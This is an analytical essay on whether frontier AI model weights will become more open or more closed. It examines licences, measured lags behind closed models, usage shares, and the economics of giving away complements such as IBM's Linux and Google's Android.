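# Will frontier AI model weights become more open or more closed? Forecasting from the structure of the industry

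## What are open weights, and what exactly is being forecast?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and offers access through an app, licensed cloud companies, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have published weights, as has Meta in the United States for much of its recent history.

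Whether the strongest models of the coming years are open-weight or closed will affect what AI costs, who can inspect it, and whether anyone can switch it off. People on both sides of the debate use "open" to mean several different things, so a forecast needs definitions precise enough to count which models are open.

### What a holder of the weights can do

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The resulting weights are stored as a file. The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

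An API customer doesn't have access to the model's weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, passes it through a hidden procedure and outputs text. The procedure may involve several models and processing before and after them. Someone with the weights, the model's architecture and a little code can compute the probability the model assigns to every possible next token and examine the internal activity that produced those probabilities. Some research on how models work is impossible without access to the weights.

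The holder can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and run it offline, so confidential records can stay on the holder's own machines. Some developers let API customers fine-tune too, but only on the developer's computers and on its terms. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see when this happens to a downloaded copy.

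These powers are less useful to a small user than they sound. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a company that did not train it, which is called third-party hosting. They use it much as they would a closed model, over the internet and paying per request. But several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can switch to another without changing models.

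### Degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open, and later scales mostly adapt it. Four levels are enough for questions about business.

The most closed models are available only through an API or an app. Models that anyone can download under a restrictive licence, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are one step more open. K3's licence lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model free of charge. But a company that sells access to language models, and whose total revenue together with its affiliates exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Every large cloud company exceeds that threshold. Products with more than 100 million monthly users must also display the name "Kimi K3". The licence for the previous generation, K2,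 added only the display rule to a standard permissive text. Moonshot therefore tightened its terms while keeping the weights available to download, a change that would not show up in a simple count of open and closed models.

A permissive licence requires users to do little more than keep the copyright notice. The usual ones are the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from software. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek's models under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. In practice, the line between permissive and restrictive licences is unclear. Lambert lists Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, while a table of models from the research group Epoch AI marks it as restricted.

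Fully open models come with their training data and code as well, so that an outsider could rebuild them. The best-known current family is OLMo, from the American institute Ai2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls an AI system open source only if the developer publishes the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement, so most models called "open source" do not fit the Initiative's definition.

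Restrictive licences are also less binding in practice than their wording suggests. Lambert remarks that much of their language has never come before a court. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Clauses aimed at large cloud companies are probably easier to enforce than clauses aimed at anonymous users, because cloud companies advertise what they host and can be sued.

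### Why a release cannot be undone

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model from their pages, which stops casual users from finding it but does not affect copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer cannot repair a flaw in those copies, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one.

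This gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't undo publication. That reason weakens quickly, though, because a model near the frontier (the highest capability among publicly available models at a given date) may be unremarkable a year later, and publishing it then attracts little attention and few users.

A company can't recall weights it has published, but it can stop publishing new ones. Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023, sold a closed model in 2026, and then went back to publishing weights, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) recounts. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies throughout. The best open-weight model can therefore never get worse. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, open models would fall behind only as fast as closed ones improved.

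### The layers of the industry

AI reaches its users through a chain of markets. *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a brief by two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Nvidia holds over 90% of the market for the chips that do the arithmetic, with gross margins above 70%. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have nearly three-quarters of that business. Developers use the rented computing and training data to train models, which people use through applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

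Competition varies greatly from layer to layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine equal firms would score. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu's figure for clouds is 1,410, which must cover a different market from Gambacorta and Shreeti's, where three firms hold three-quarters of the market and would score at least 1,875 by themselves. Even so, the figures clearly show that model developers have many rivals and buy from chip suppliers that have few.

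*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) mapped the twenty largest AI firms and found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent were active in most or all layers of the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic built frontier models but had little to sell in chips or cloud services.

Three ideas from economics connect these layers to the choice between open and closed weights. Two products are complements if demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and petrol. Computing is a complement of models, because anyone who downloads a free model still needs machines to run it.

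Lock-in occurs when a customer stays with a supplier because switching would be expensive or difficult. Cloud companies create it with fees for moving data out and software that works only on their own systems. An open-weight model reduces it because the customer can move the same model to another host.

Bundling means selling several products only or mainly as one package. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, the programming platform most AI developers have learned, so a rival with an equally good chip still has to offer a replacement for CUDA. A closed model inside its maker's own app is also a bundle.

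### Three quantities to forecast

"Will AI become more open?" is too vague to have a right or wrong answer. It contains three measurable questions, and their answers can move in opposite directions.

One quantity to forecast is the lag, the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI measures scores with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its average lag for the first months of 2026 was about four months. The lag on any single day grows by a month every month until a strong open model appears, then drops. Measuring the day after a big open release will therefore show a trend towards openness, and measuring the day before will show the reverse, so only averages over several releases are worth forecasting.

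A second quantity is the number of leading developers that publish the weights of their flagship, meaning their most capable released model. Counting only flagships changes which developers are included. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and two days later it released GPT-5 through its API and apps. They score 141 and 150 on Epoch AI's index. From that week on, OpenAI counted as a developer that publishes weights, but not as one that publishes the weights of its best model. Alibaba similarly released an open Qwen3 model in July 2025 and the larger Qwen3-Max, available only by API, in September.

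The remaining quantity is the share of use that goes to open models, which depends on whether use is measured in tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter text) or money. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from dozens of developers. Open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, because they cost much more per token. The data cover only customers who chose a service for mixing models, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies, such as banks, that run open models on their own servers.

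The three measures can move in different directions because different people's decisions drive them. A single company can keep the lag short by publishing strong models even if every other developer closes its own. Customers can switch to open models that are no closer to the frontier than before, if those models have become good enough for the job and are cheap. Something like that seems to have happened in 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the lag had widened slightly since October, in a year when the open share of OpenRouter's tokens more than doubled. A forecast of "more open" would have been right about the share of tokens and wrong about the lag.

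### Forecasting from who profits

Forecasting from industry structure means identifying the layer in which a company earns its money, then working out which models it would benefit from publishing. It relies little on what the company says it believes. A forecast based on stated beliefs would have missed Meta's July 2026 launch of Muse Spark 1.1 with closed weights and a price list, after three years of arguing for open weights. TheSequence's *Spark, Compute, and the Two Metas* (2026) contrasts the launch with the company's earlier advocacy.

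Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* explains Meta's release of a 30-billion-parameter model by the structure of its business. It argues that Meta makes its money from advertising and would have won little paid business for the model, because free ones of that size were already available. Giving it away therefore cost Meta almost nothing, while rivals that sell access to their models would lose income by doing the same.

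That is plausible, but Meta also relied on advertising in July, when it kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed. A company's main source of income cannot by itself explain two opposite decisions a few weeks apart. The explanation must also include each model's size and the revenue Meta could expect from it. Alphabet and Moonshot are also hard to explain by income source alone. Alphabet earns money in every layer but keeps its best Gemini models closed, and Moonshot publishes its strongest weights although models are its business. Akimitsu repeats a related warning from competition economists that market power cannot be inferred from a concentration figure without considering how the particular industry works.

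The prediction therefore requires identifying which revenue a release would destroy, which it would raise, and whether the same company collects both. This makes Moonshot's licence look less odd. It lets almost everyone use Kimi K3 for free, with an exception for large companies that would sell access to the model in competition with Moonshot. If a developer had no income apart from selling access to its models and still published its flagship under a permissive licence, release after release, that would be much harder to explain on the structural view.

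## How far behind the frontier are open models, and how much are they used?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier range from about two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from which tests analysts choose and what they count as catching up, so an estimate means little without knowing both.

### Dating each release

The simplest way to measure the lag starts from the open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) defined the lag at release as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching an equal or higher score and the open model's weights becoming public. He calculated this for each major open-weight model using the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale, whereas the company's better-known Intelligence Index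 changes its tests between versions.

By this rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. These lags show no clear trend, and there are good reasons not to fit one to them.

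A small difference in score can change the measured lag a lot, because the closed frontier rises in steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had also scored 323, about 4% lower, its lag on the day of release would have been 148 days, because the matching closed model would have been one release older.

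Ergo arguably belongs in a different series. It came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored lower, so it never led the open models, and Raschka includes it as the best American one. Without it, the first and last lags in the series differ by a week. The figures measure each model's lag on the day of release, when it is smallest. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

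The apparent trend also depends on the index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, redrew a chart of the lag using Epoch AI's scores instead of Artificial Analysis's. The original chart showed the lag collapsing at the end, and the new curve was noticeably different.

### Averaging over every day

Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 to avoid the problem of release days. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so it recalculated the index many times from resampled results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap is four months under this rule and six months if the open model must have the higher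 score outright.

For predicting when an open model will equal a particular closed one, six months is a safer estimate than four. Four months is roughly how long an open model takes to become hard to distinguish from an older closed one, which is a generous standard. Epoch AI also measured the gap in index points. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which Epoch AI likened to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

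Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months was an average over January 2023 to October 2025, while the newer one is an average over five months. The one-month rise is therefore weak evidence that open models are falling behind. The gap in points has since shrunk, and Mozilla put it at five on 1 September.

Mozilla also estimated the lag using the length of the tasks a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that length was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data for open and closed models and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind, close to Epoch AI's figure.

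In the same fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile because Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and Raschka's dates, which run to December, do not show the gap shrinking steadily toward zero.

### One model, several lags

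The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Several groups measured it within weeks of each other, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), applied much the same method as Raschka to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran their own evaluations.

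| Who measured GLM-5.2 | On what | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index of public benchmarks | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

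Neither government body sells models, although CAISI is part of the US government, which regards Chinese AI as a rival. AISI had found earlier open models 6 to 10 months behind, so the lag narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has newer figures. In October 2026 it put GLM-5.3, the next version, 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. In September it found open models about 7 months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, where the best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

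Open models tend to lag further behind on benchmarks whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI reports the same tendency and thinks it plausible that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, the general indices overstate how capable open models are, and the four-month lag they show is closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate.

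The lag also varies with the kind of work. In Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with the best closed models of the summer, K3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line work (88.3 against 88.8) and was ahead on building websites. On professional tasks graded by experts, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means that graders would prefer Fable 5's work in about 63 of 100 pairings. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

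### What a lag in months can hide

Suppose open and closed models improve at the same exponential rate. If the length of tasks they can handle doubles every *D* months and open models lag by *L* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The lag and the ratio stay constant, but the difference in hours grows. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open model can handle tasks of about 7 hours, a difference of 5 hours. Two doublings later, the lengths are 48 hours and about 28 hours, a difference of 20.

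The value of those extra hours depends on the buyer. In Mozilla's account of mid-2026, both open and closed models could do tasks of under eight hours, neither could do tasks of over twelve, and only closed models could do those in between. If that range includes valuable work, such as large software projects, a four-month lead can support a large business. A buyer who wants routine documents summarised gains nothing from that lead, and each year open models can do more jobs. Even if the lag stays constant, then, closed developers could earn more from their lead, and most customers could stop needing it.

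A lag also doesn't measure how far the frontier has advanced since the matching model came out. When yaroslavvb put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind, it scored 51 on the index and the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 arrived two months later and matched models from before those jumps, so its lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than its predecessors' despite the jumps. In December Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 93 days on Raschka's index and stood 31 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The lag would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had led by one point.

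All of these methods measure the lag from the date a closed model became available to the public. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI adds that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. For example, Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and the tested version as released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. An open model that matched o3 on the release date would have a lag of zero measured from release, but nearly four months measured from publication.

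Open developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so the measured lag should be corrected by the difference between closed and open developers' delays. This correction probably makes the lag longer, because a developer that sells access has more reason to keep a strong model for its own use, and a further reason to wait when the model has the most dangerous capabilities. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much longer.

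### Share of tokens and share of money

The best data on use come from companies that pass requests between customers and models. OpenRouter counts the traffic in its marketplace. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) covers the gateway that connects its customers' applications to models from many developers. Databricks, which sells a data platform to companies, publishes an index of what its customers run, and *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports the index's November figures. All three companies benefit when customers use many models rather than one.

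The main source on large companies is Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. It combines the venture capital firm's own estimates with a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, which the polling company Morning Consult conducted in September. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the leading closed developer, and in OpenRouter, a marketplace with many open models.

Vercel's most recent figures, for August, come by way of Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*.

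| Source | Whose use | Date (2026) | Open share of tokens | Open share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Marketplace customers | Late November | 78% | Just over a quarter |
| Vaughan-Nichols, from Vercel | Applications on its gateway | August | 56% | 14% |
| Blake, from Databricks | Its enterprise customers | November | 31% | Not given |
| Menlo Ventures | US enterprises | September | 19% | 4% |

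Open models have a smaller share among large companies with procurement departments than among developers who compare models. If Menlo's numbers are even roughly right, OpenRouter traffic is not representative of American enterprises, although *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, calls it a representative cross-section.

All four sources agree that the open share of tokens has grown, mostly within months. Databricks put it at 7.3% in July. On Vercel's gateway it was 11% in April and 29% in June, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports 36% for July. A few customers and a few models account for much of this. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that roughly one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, and warns against treating one gateway as the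 market. DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% in April to 22.6% in June, and in July DeepSeek V4 Flash alone accounted for nearly a fifth. The lead among open models can change quickly. The venture investor Tunguz found that on OpenRouter it passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, and then to several others, within about a year.

Software agents make token counts harder to interpret. An agent calls a model many times per job and rereads its own work each time, so it uses far more tokens than a person chatting. Agents accounted for 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, while weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. Applying the open shares to those totals implies that open-model traffic grew more than a hundredfold. Closed-model traffic grew about fifteenfold but lost share. Counting requests instead of tokens removes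 the effect of long texts, though not of repeated calls. An open developer leads by that measure too. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek passed Google in weekly text requests on 3 August, after Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

The token and spending shares in the table imply that closed tokens cost about ten times as much as open ones on OpenRouter, eight times as much on Vercel's gateway and five or six times as much in Menlo's survey. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic handled about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens and took roughly half of the spending. Yet according to Mozilla, the best open model in early September cost 60% as much as the best closed one. Customers of open models must therefore be buying mostly small, cheap ones, so the surge in tokens is weak evidence about demand for open models near the frontier.

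Open models' share of enterprise tokens rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, according to Menlo data reported by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The price of open models had dropped to about a third of its former level, reaching $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Open use grew 22.5 times and closed use 12.1 times, according to another Chinese account of the same Menlo report, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

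On Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending rose from under 4% in June to nearly 9% in July and 14% in August. Part of the August increase may come from higher prices, since DeepSeek raised its list prices that month, by 2.3 to 4.6 times for output.

### Where the 88% comes from

The claim that three providers hold 88% of enterprise API use comes from Menlo's previous report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). It gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, leaving 12% for Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and smaller providers. The report presents these as shares of usage, but according to a footnote they approximate dollars. In November 2025, an independent firm asked 495 American decision-makers what proportion of their AI workloads ran on each model. Tully and colleagues then weighted the answers by the size of each company's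 applications and checked them against published finances.

The 88% figure is an investor's estimate of spending in one country, and it is out of date. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, a total of 95%. Their combined share grew in the same year that the open share of tokens nearly doubled.

The ranking of companies within the 88% is open to dispute. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a January 2026 survey of 100 large companies by the rival venture firm a16z, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of their spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Each firm's survey put a company it had invested in first, which may partly reflect which customers each firm could reach and is a reason to distrust both rankings. Both surveys found demand for closed models, however. More than a third of the companies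 in a16z's sample preferred them, and that preference was growing.

Menlo's totals for enterprise spending in 2025 also left out what companies paid cloud providers and specialist hosts to run models, and much of the money that open models generate goes to those firms. Tully and colleagues calculated market shares separately from the totals, so the omission may not affect the 88%, but dividing open-model spending by the totals will understate open models' share.

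### Developers, downloads and uncounted use

A survey of developers can reach companies that run models on their own servers. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found in 2026 that 79% of the developers they surveyed used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. The shares using only open models, only closed models, or both add up to 100%, so the figures leave out developers who use neither.

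In Mozilla's survey of 954 professional developers, open models reached production (use in a live product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers at larger companies were more likely to get closed models into production, but company size made no difference for open ones. Mozilla blames tooling rather than the models' ability, and the respondents' complaints mostly fit that explanation. Infrastructure cost was named by 27%, security and compliance by 26%, and maintenance by 24%, while 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so its finding that closed models reach production more often is more credible than its explanation. The complaints also leave out developers who never tried an open model because a closed one was better.

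Counts of downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face are the other obvious measure of use, but a poor one. An automated system may download the same file each time it starts, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a host with a million customers. Counts of public projects have a similar weakness. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, but acknowledges that publishing a project does not make it meaningfully open.

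Some use of open models does not appear in any of these sources. Menlo's 2026 report describes how the American company Cursor built its coding product on a Chinese open-weight model that it trained further. A programmer who pays for Cursor may not know which model it runs on, and would probably not mention it in a survey. Only 10% of AI developers trained models further in this way in 2026, up from 6% the year before.

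## Why would a company give away a model that is expensive to train?

A company can profit from giving a product away if it sells something else that people use alongside it. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, made this argument about software in his 2002 blog essay *Strategy Letter V*. Large public companies were then paying teams of programmers to write open-source software, and Spolsky thought they did it to make money.

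Spolsky's argument starts from complements, which are products usually bought together. A Miami hotel owner, for example, wants flights to Miami to be cheap, because more visitors let the hotel charge more. The lowest price that can last is the commodity price, which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. He advises companies to push the prices of their products' complements down to that level.

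A company can also make a complement cheaper without giving it away. IBM documented the interfaces between the parts of its first PC so that other manufacturers could make memory cards and printers for it, and cheap add-ons helped to sell PCs. Microsoft then did the same thing to IBM. It gave IBM a non-exclusive license to an operating system, sold the same system to companies that had cloned the PC, and collected a fee on each machine as PCs became cheap and interchangeable.

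Intel took another route in 1995, according to *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026), a memo to investors. Intel wanted computers to be cheaper so that it could sell more processors, but it had 85% of the processor market, and cutting its own prices would have lowered its margin on every processor it sold. So it began making motherboards and took about 15% of that market. It set low prices that the other makers had to match, which made motherboards cheaper while Intel gave up margin only on its own.

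### Copper, zinc and brass

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the economics in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined that copper and zinc were used only to make brass, that a different monopolist sold each metal, and that production cost nothing. Let *F*(*p*) be the quantity of brass that people buy at price *p*. Each monopolist sets the price of its metal to maximise its own income, and adding the two conditions for a maximum gives *F*(*p*) + ½*pF*′(*p*) = 0. A single owner of both metals would choose the price at which *F*(*p*) + *pF*′(*p*) = 0, which is always lower.

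Two monopolists therefore make brass more expensive than one would. When the copper seller raises its price, people buy less brass and the zinc seller loses sales, but the copper seller has no reason to consider that loss. If the two merged, they would earn more and their customers would pay less.

*Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022), a history of the idea, extends it to any number of sellers. With *n* sellers, the combined mark-up as a share of the price equals *n* divided by the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). Linnemer also found the same idea in an 1839 book on canals by the American engineer Charles Ellet, who calculated that dividing a canal line between two companies would raise the total toll by a third.

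### What a free model is worth to a seller of computing

The copper and zinc example also works with computing and an AI model. Suppose buyers need both, the quantity they buy is 100 minus the sum of the two prices, and neither product costs anything to supply. If the price of computing is *c* and the price of the model is *m*, the computing seller earns *c*(100 − *c* − *m*), which is highest when *c* = (100 − *m*)/2. Likewise, the model seller earns the most when *m* = (100 − *c*)/2. Both equations hold only when each seller charges 33.3. Buyers then pay 66.7 per unit in total and buy 33.3 units, and each seller earns 1,111.

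If the model is free, the computing seller charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. It gains 1,389, so it would pay up to that much to make the model free. Buyers also gain, because the total price falls from 66.7 to 50, which removes Ellet's extra third. The model seller loses its entire income.

The most the computing seller would pay for a free model depends on which seller sets its price first. The economist Francis Edgeworth objected in 1897 that one seller would go first and anticipate the other's response. With this demand, the first seller charges 50 and the second charges 25. The computing seller earns 1,250 if it goes first and 625 if it goes second, so the most it would pay is 1,250 in the first case and 1,875 in the second.

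It could instead buy the model company. The owners would want at least the 1,111 they now earn, so building a substitute and giving it away is better than buying only if it costs less than their asking price. Contracts might also work. Linnemer cites a proof by the economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole that voluntary price caps are enough to solve Cournot's problem.

### When giving it away pays

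The ceiling of 1,389 assumes one company sells all the computing. A company that captures only a fifth of the gain would pay at most 278. Even 278 is probably too high, because rival computing sellers would also undercut one another. If they pushed the price of computing down to its cost, extra demand would earn them nothing and none of them would pay for a free model. On this reasoning, Nvidia, which has few serious rivals in AI chips, has more to gain from free models than any single cloud company.

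The free model must also be good enough to take customers from the paid one. If every buyer values the paid model at 20 more than the free one, its seller can still charge 20. The table shows how quickly the gain shrinks.

| Situation | Price of computing | Price of paid model | Computing seller earns | Most it would pay for the free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | – |
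| Free model as good as the paid one | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,389 |
| Paid model worth 20 more to buyers | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 489 |
| Paid model worth 33.3 more, or above | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 0 |

In the last row the free model might as well not exist, although it costs as much to train as before.

The effort of switching has the same effect as a difference in quality. Sun Microsystems gave away an office suite, StarOffice, but few Microsoft Office users moved to it, because learning new software takes time even when the software is free. Spolsky admitted that he kept using Microsoft's browser instead of a free one he thought better because he was too used to one keyboard shortcut. Gee similarly argues that OpenOffice and desktop Linux failed to displace Microsoft because customers were paying for file formats, habits and connections to other programs, which free code did not replace. Gee adds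 that free software needs somebody to run and support it, as Red Hat did for Linux.

The gain is also smaller if competition has already lowered the model's price. At a price of 10, the computing seller would already be earning 2,025, and making the model free would add only 475. This seriously limits how well Cournot applies to AI, where model developers have many rivals. Research by Alessandro Kadner-Graziano, described in ProMarket, found that the effect appears only in certain scenarios. If another company is already giving away an equally good model, paying for a second one adds nothing, so each seller of computing would prefer that a competitor pay.

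Finally, the gain must exceed the cost. Models become outdated so quickly that the computing seller has to count the cost of training a replacement every year or so.

### IBM and Linux

IBM is the standard example of the strategy. In early 2001 Sam Palmisano, then a senior executive, announced that IBM would spend $1 billion that year on Linux, the free operating system. In the part of his speech reproduced in *IBM.com* (Webster, 2001), he said that IBM spent $5 billion a year on research and development and could not match the work of Linux's volunteers while still giving shareholders an acceptable return.

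The billion is a doubtful figure because it covered sales, services and support as well as development. *IBM and Linux* (Vaughan-Nichols) cites analysts who pointed out that it paid for a division that also worked on AIX, IBM's own proprietary operating system. IBM refused to give a breakdown, but one of its senior vice presidents claimed that sales of software and machines had recouped most of the money within a year. *Linux Brings In $1 Billion in Revenue for IBM* (Galli, 2003) reported more than $1 billion of Linux-related revenue for 2002. But revenue is not profit, and some of those customers would otherwise have bought IBM machines running AIX. Nobody outside IBM could calculate the gain that the theory needs.

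What IBM gave away and what it kept is better evidence. By the mid-2000s IBM was reportedly spending $100 million a year on Linux and other open-source projects, according to *IBM's Pragmatic Embrace of Open Source* in Communications of the ACM. It had donated parts of AIX to Linux, but proprietary software still brought in about a quarter of its revenue and a much larger share of its profit. IBM also sold expensive hardware, its own programs that ran on Linux, and consulting. In 2013, eWEEK reported, IBM announced another $1 billion for Linux on its own Power servers, so the benefit was more likely to go to IBM than to rival hardware makers.

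IBM also paid for only part of the Linux development it benefited from. Companies together invested more than $1 billion a year in Linux, so IBM's share was at most about a tenth. IBM had spent half a billion dollars on its own proprietary PC operating system, OS/2, which failed. A company that trains a model alone and then publishes it has no partners to share the cost.

### Android

Google earns most of its money from search advertising. It had to pay Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone, and Apple could ask for more as phones spread. Google responded with Android, a phone operating system with published source code that manufacturers could use for free. It also shared advertising revenue with manufacturers and phone networks, in effect paying them to adopt Android. Techdirt's *Android, Economic Moats* (2011) quotes the venture investor Bill Gurley calling Android and the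 Chrome browser "very expensive and very aggressive" moats around the search business.

Anyone who can copy an operating system can also remove its search engine, and Google used contracts to prevent that on Android. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) announced a fine of €4.34 billion for restrictions meant to steer traffic on Android devices to Google's search engine. Manufacturers had to install Google's search app and browser if they wanted its app store. Those that wanted Google's apps also could not sell any devices running an unapproved version of Android, according to SCL's *Google Fine for Android Dominance Actions*. Google replied that Android had created more choice for everyone. Europe's highest court upheld a fine reduced to €4.125 billion in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026).

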